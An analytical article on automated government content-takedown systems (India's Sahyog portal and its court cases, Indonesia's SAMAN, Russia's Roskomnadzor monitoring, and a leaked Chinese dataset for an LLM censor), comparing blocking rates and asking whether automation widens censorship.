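X asked the Karnataka High Court to declare the Sahyog portal unlawful. Officers who use it rely on Section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, under which a company loses its immunity if it leaves unlawful material up after the government notifies it. X argued that this provision sets a condition for immunity and gives officials no power to order anything. Only Section 69A gives them that power, and India's Supreme Court upheld that section together with its safeguards in *Shreya Singhal* (2015).

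On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the challenge. *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, by the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, sets out his reasons. He held that X, as a foreign company, cannot claim the free-speech right that India's constitution gives to citizens. He thought *Shreya Singhal* no longer settled the matter, because it concerned an earlier set of rules and relied on an American precedent from the internet's early days. He also feared that unlawful content would do its damage while officials went through the "rigamarole of procedure" under Section 69A. After examining a notice sent to X that named the web address and the relevant offence, he concluded that officers were not acting on a whim.

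The first reason is the weakest answer to the censorship complaint. Digipub, an association of 92 digital news publishers, joined the case on X's side and pointed out that its members are Indian citizens who do have the right. According to SFLC.in, the judge appears to have overlooked this. SFLC.in also notes that the sections of the Act at issue have not changed since 2015. The last reason proves little, because an officer can name an offence and still be wrong about whether the post amounts to it.

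The government's own arguments make the portal harder to defend. The government told the court that only Section 69A allows binding blocking orders and that Sahyog is an administrative channel. A notice would then be closer to a warning, like the letters Rhode Island's commission sent to a book wholesaler in *Bantam Books*. Companies obey most of the notices even though the government has never carried out the threat behind them. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee found that no platform had ever lost its immunity, according to ThePrint's *No platform’s ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026).

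The government's lawyer also gave examples of the information that officers target, including posts "showing the Nation in a poor state", a description that fits accurate reports on hunger or police violence.

X appealed, arguing that deciding whether content is unlawful is a job for judges and that police cannot label a post defamatory on their own, Scroll reports. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court suspended the appeal and three related cases because the government wants the Supreme Court to hear them all itself, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay High Court then postponed the comedian Kunal Kamra's challenge indefinitely, Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports. Officers can keep using the portal in the meantime.

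Other courts want the portal to do more. In August X asked the Gujarat High Court to change a direction requiring the company to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In October the Supreme Court of India's *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026) considered the need for a national database of digital fingerprints and web addresses of child abuse material, the portal's role, and safeguards including proper notice and complaints. Automatic blocking is easiest to justify for this kind of content. But once every large platform has connected its software to the portal, a later government could add other lists with little extra work.

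In the newest case, the social media head of the opposition Indian Youth Congress sued two ministries and Meta in the Delhi High Court on 25 November 2026. In his petition, he calls Meta's systems "an instrument for the suppression of lawful political expression", as Sinha (2026) reports in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*.

### The inspector's notices

Sahyog leaves the decision to a person, so it formally satisfies much of what supporters of human decisions ask for, but that can mean little in practice. X sent the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta two notices from police in different districts, both signed by inspectors, who are fairly junior officers. One concerned a video of pilgrims blocking a highway, which the police said promoted violence. Gupta told Singh, in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, that when he called senior officers in both districts,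 they said they knew nothing about the notices.

Gupta at least learned which police forces had complained. The News Minute reports that Meta usually tells users which authority was behind a restriction, but that in India it does not, citing legal obligations. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) describes messages that gave no explanation to users whose posts were blocked under Section 69A. Without a name or a reason, a speaker cannot question the official accountable for the decision.

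Several of the known removals look like suppression of ordinary journalism and politics. The Wire lost posts about alleged Chinese encroachment on Indian territory and about a murder-plot case in an American court. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders describes another case in *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*. Most of these accounts come from the people affected, who naturally think their posts were lawful, but the government's secrecy makes it hard to show otherwise.

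The government says it is fighting crime. According to its figures in Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026), state governments flagged 82 per cent of the 298,000 addresses, and all of them involved cybercrime or other unlawful activity. The government says most of what its cybercrime centre has flagged over the past two years concerned international fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children, and that ministries and state governments periodically review the notices.

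Both accounts can be true. If 95 per cent of the addresses were scams and abuse, the remaining 5 per cent would still be about 15,000 posts in five months, or nearly 100 a day. The government could answer its critics by letting independent lawyers read a random sample of 1,000.

### Indonesia's SAMAN system

Indonesia's communications ministry built SAMAN to make platforms obey removal orders faster. The system sends each order to the platform through a direct software link, starts a deadline, and escalates to formal warnings and fines if the company does not comply. Automated searches help find the content, and the ministry decides what to order removed. The fines can be small. In October 2025 the ministry fined X about 80 million rupiah, less than $5,000, over pornographic content. The ministry can also block the whole platform, which is a much stronger threat.

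According to the ministry's figures, roughly three-quarters of the items it acted on in the year after October 2024 involved online gambling, which is illegal in Indonesia. An advertisement for an online casino is much easier to recognize than incitement, so the system probably makes few serious mistakes when it blocks gambling content.

In March 2026 the ministry's Decree 127 gave platforms four hours to remove disinformation and hate speech. The system that removes casino advertisements can now also carry orders to remove disputed claims, with little time for companies to object. Political use is a realistic worry because, during the protests of August 2025, the government summoned Meta and TikTok over content it described as disinformation and hatred.

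Meta restricted more than 23 million items in Indonesia in the second half of 2025 and just over 41,000 in India, which has about five times as many people, according to company figures reported by The News Minute. Meta attributes the higher numbers in its reports to a few countries that require it to restrict content automatically and at scale. Indonesia is very probably one of them.

This comparison is the clearest sign that automation increases volume, since the same company reported both figures for the same six months. But most of the Indonesian items may be gambling advertisements, which India's government may not have asked Meta to remove, so the 560-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of automation alone.

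Human decisions might not have prevented those 23 million restrictions either. Approving them all within six months would have required about 2,600 officials at five minutes per item, but only 85 at ten seconds per item.

### Inside the Russian censor's office

The best evidence that staff shortages limit censorship comes from Russia. In 2022 hackers copied an archive from an agency that does monitoring for the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* draws on more than two million documents, images and emails from that archive.

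The agency's software searched for keywords, and operators then checked each result. Confirmed results went to another department and then to the regulator. One analyst said she prepared at least 100 reports of suspected violations a day, which leaves less than four minutes for each in a six-hour shift. When managers asked for creative ideas to improve the work, an employee replied that the staff had no time to spare.

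The agency's managers wanted to automate monitoring because people could not keep up with it. Their list of topics to monitor included criticism of Russian healthcare, education, living standards and the president. Much of this speech stayed online because nobody had time to find it, so better software would have let the agency suppress more.

Oculus was meant to do this for pictures and video, scanning 200,000 images a day at a planned cost of 445 million roubles over three years. Its targets included calls to demonstrate, caricatures of Vladimir Putin and men wearing make-up. The agency said in February 2023 that the system was running.

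Early text detectors were worst at some of the political categories. In January 2022, operators confirmed 79 per cent of what a neural network had flagged as child pornography and 72 per cent of what it had flagged as drug content, but only 14 per cent for the Islamic State and 20 per cent for the Ukrainian nationalist group Right Sector. Today's language models would do far better, but removing the operators at that time would have led to many more wrongful blocks.

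A machine-learning expert who attended the agency's conferences told IStories that the plan was too expensive to compete with a few hundred badly paid moderators. The arithmetic supports him for Oculus, at least on the cost of looking at images. If a person looks at each image for five seconds, about 46 people can get through 200,000 in a six-hour day. This estimate leaves out the work of finding and collecting the images.

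Russian officials have since claimed that AI cut the time needed to detect banned content from 48 hours to six. If that is true, it matters a great deal for news. But detection time does not measure how many more posts the regulator blocks or how many detections are correct.

In November 2026 it emerged that Roskomnadzor had also built a machine-learning system to filter internet traffic. According to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026), it cost 2.27 billion roubles, about five times the planned budget for Oculus, and supplements Russia's existing packet-inspection equipment. It uses a Russian model and runs on the agency's own computers. Roskomnadzor has disclosed nothing else, so outsiders don't know what the system looks for, how often it is wrong or whether anyone checks its decisions. Because people can't examine every connection in a country's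 traffic, the system's blocks are fully automated unless it only proposes rules for staff to approve.

### Language models in Chinese censorship

The Russian engineers studied China's system as a model and called it the most complex in the world. Chinese platforms must find forbidden speech themselves, and they use large teams of moderators as well as software.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch examined a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples assembled for a language model instructed to flag sensitive content about politics, social life and the military. The examples included a complaint about rural poverty and a business owner's account of police extortion. The database's stated purpose was "public opinion work", a phrase Chinese authorities use for censorship and propaganda. The latest entries dated from December 2024.

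TechCrunch could not establish who had built the database, so the database is evidence that someone was preparing such a system, but not that the state had used it. Its examples include complaints about poverty, which need not contain a forbidden word, and the model also had to look for satire that uses historical stories to comment on current leaders. A keyword filter misses most writing of this kind, and moderators can read only some of it.

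Language models may widen censorship in a way that counts of blocked posts do not capture, because they let states forbid a meaning as well as a list of words. A ministry that could once block only posts containing a politician's nickname could now block posts suggesting that he is corrupt, however they are worded.

### Two hundred times or seven

The Indian figures seem to show that automation caused a large increase in blocking. Between October 2024 and October 2025, agencies sent 2,312 orders through Sahyog to 19 platforms, or about six a day. Between March and July 2026, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube alone received about 195,000, or 1,275 a day, about 200 times the earlier rate.

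The two figures probably count different things. The 2,312 orders cannot measure all earlier blocking, since X alone received 29,118 requests through all channels in half a year. One early order may also have covered many posts, while the later figures of 195,000 orders and 298,000 addresses imply an average of about 1.5 addresses per order.

Counting web addresses gives a fairer comparison. ThePrint reports that by March 2026 the government had sent platforms 141,000 addresses since Sahyog's launch, or roughly 280 a day. The Home Ministry's figure for 2024–25 is similar, at 290 posts a day, according to The Wire. The later rate of about 1,950 a day is still about seven times higher.

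Part of that increase would probably have happened without the portal. The IT ministry's blocking orders, which go through the slower Section 69A procedure, rose from about 6,000 a year until 2023 to 24,300 in 2025, according to Madhyamam's *Centre doubles online sites’ blocking in 1 year; claims AI, deepfake*. Officials attributed the rise to deepfakes and misleading posts. The government quadrupled these orders despite the cumbersome procedure, so it clearly wants to block more, regardless of the effort each order takes.

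Politics changed too, with student protests over the handling of national exams running from 6 June 2026 until the education minister resigned on 25 July. A senior official said that a "considerable share" of the orders came during the protests, according to The Wire. After one large demonstration, the Instagram account of the Cockroach Janata Party, a satirical movement that helped lead the protests, became temporarily unavailable in India. The account now has more than 24 million followers, and a government that wanted such a prominent account offline would have blocked it manually if it had no automated system.

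Requiring a judge's approval does not by itself keep blocking rare, especially if one order can cover thousands of copies. In one report on India, Meta says it restricted over 9,000 items at the direction of two ministries and the cybercrime centre, and over 22,000 in response to court orders that police had passed on. The court orders concerned AI-generated content about local politicians.

China shows how much speech a state can suppress mainly with human labour. Tao Zhu and other researchers tracked deletions on the social network Weibo in 2012, before language models could read posts. Nearly 90 per cent of the deletions they observed happened within a day of posting, and almost 30 per cent within half an hour. They estimated that about 4,200 workers could have read every Weibo post. Simple filters reduced the work. Labour costs do little to limit suppression where wages are low and the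 government cares enough.

Automation can also grow for years without spreading to political speech, as Italy's Piracy Shield has done in blocking sports streams. By reducing the work of blocking, automation makes wider censorship possible, and judging by the Russian emails, some governments seem to be waiting for that capacity. Whether a government uses it against its critics depends on its laws, its courts and how much it fears those critics.

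India could provide a better test by publishing its orders monthly, listing the agency, offence and platform for each. Three changes came at different times. The government's portal saved officers work, its three-hour deadline put pressure on companies, and the software link Meta then built ensured that orders took effect. If orders to Instagram jumped when the link went live and orders to YouTube did not, the link is a likely cause. If orders to both platforms jumped in the second week of June, the protests are a better explanation.
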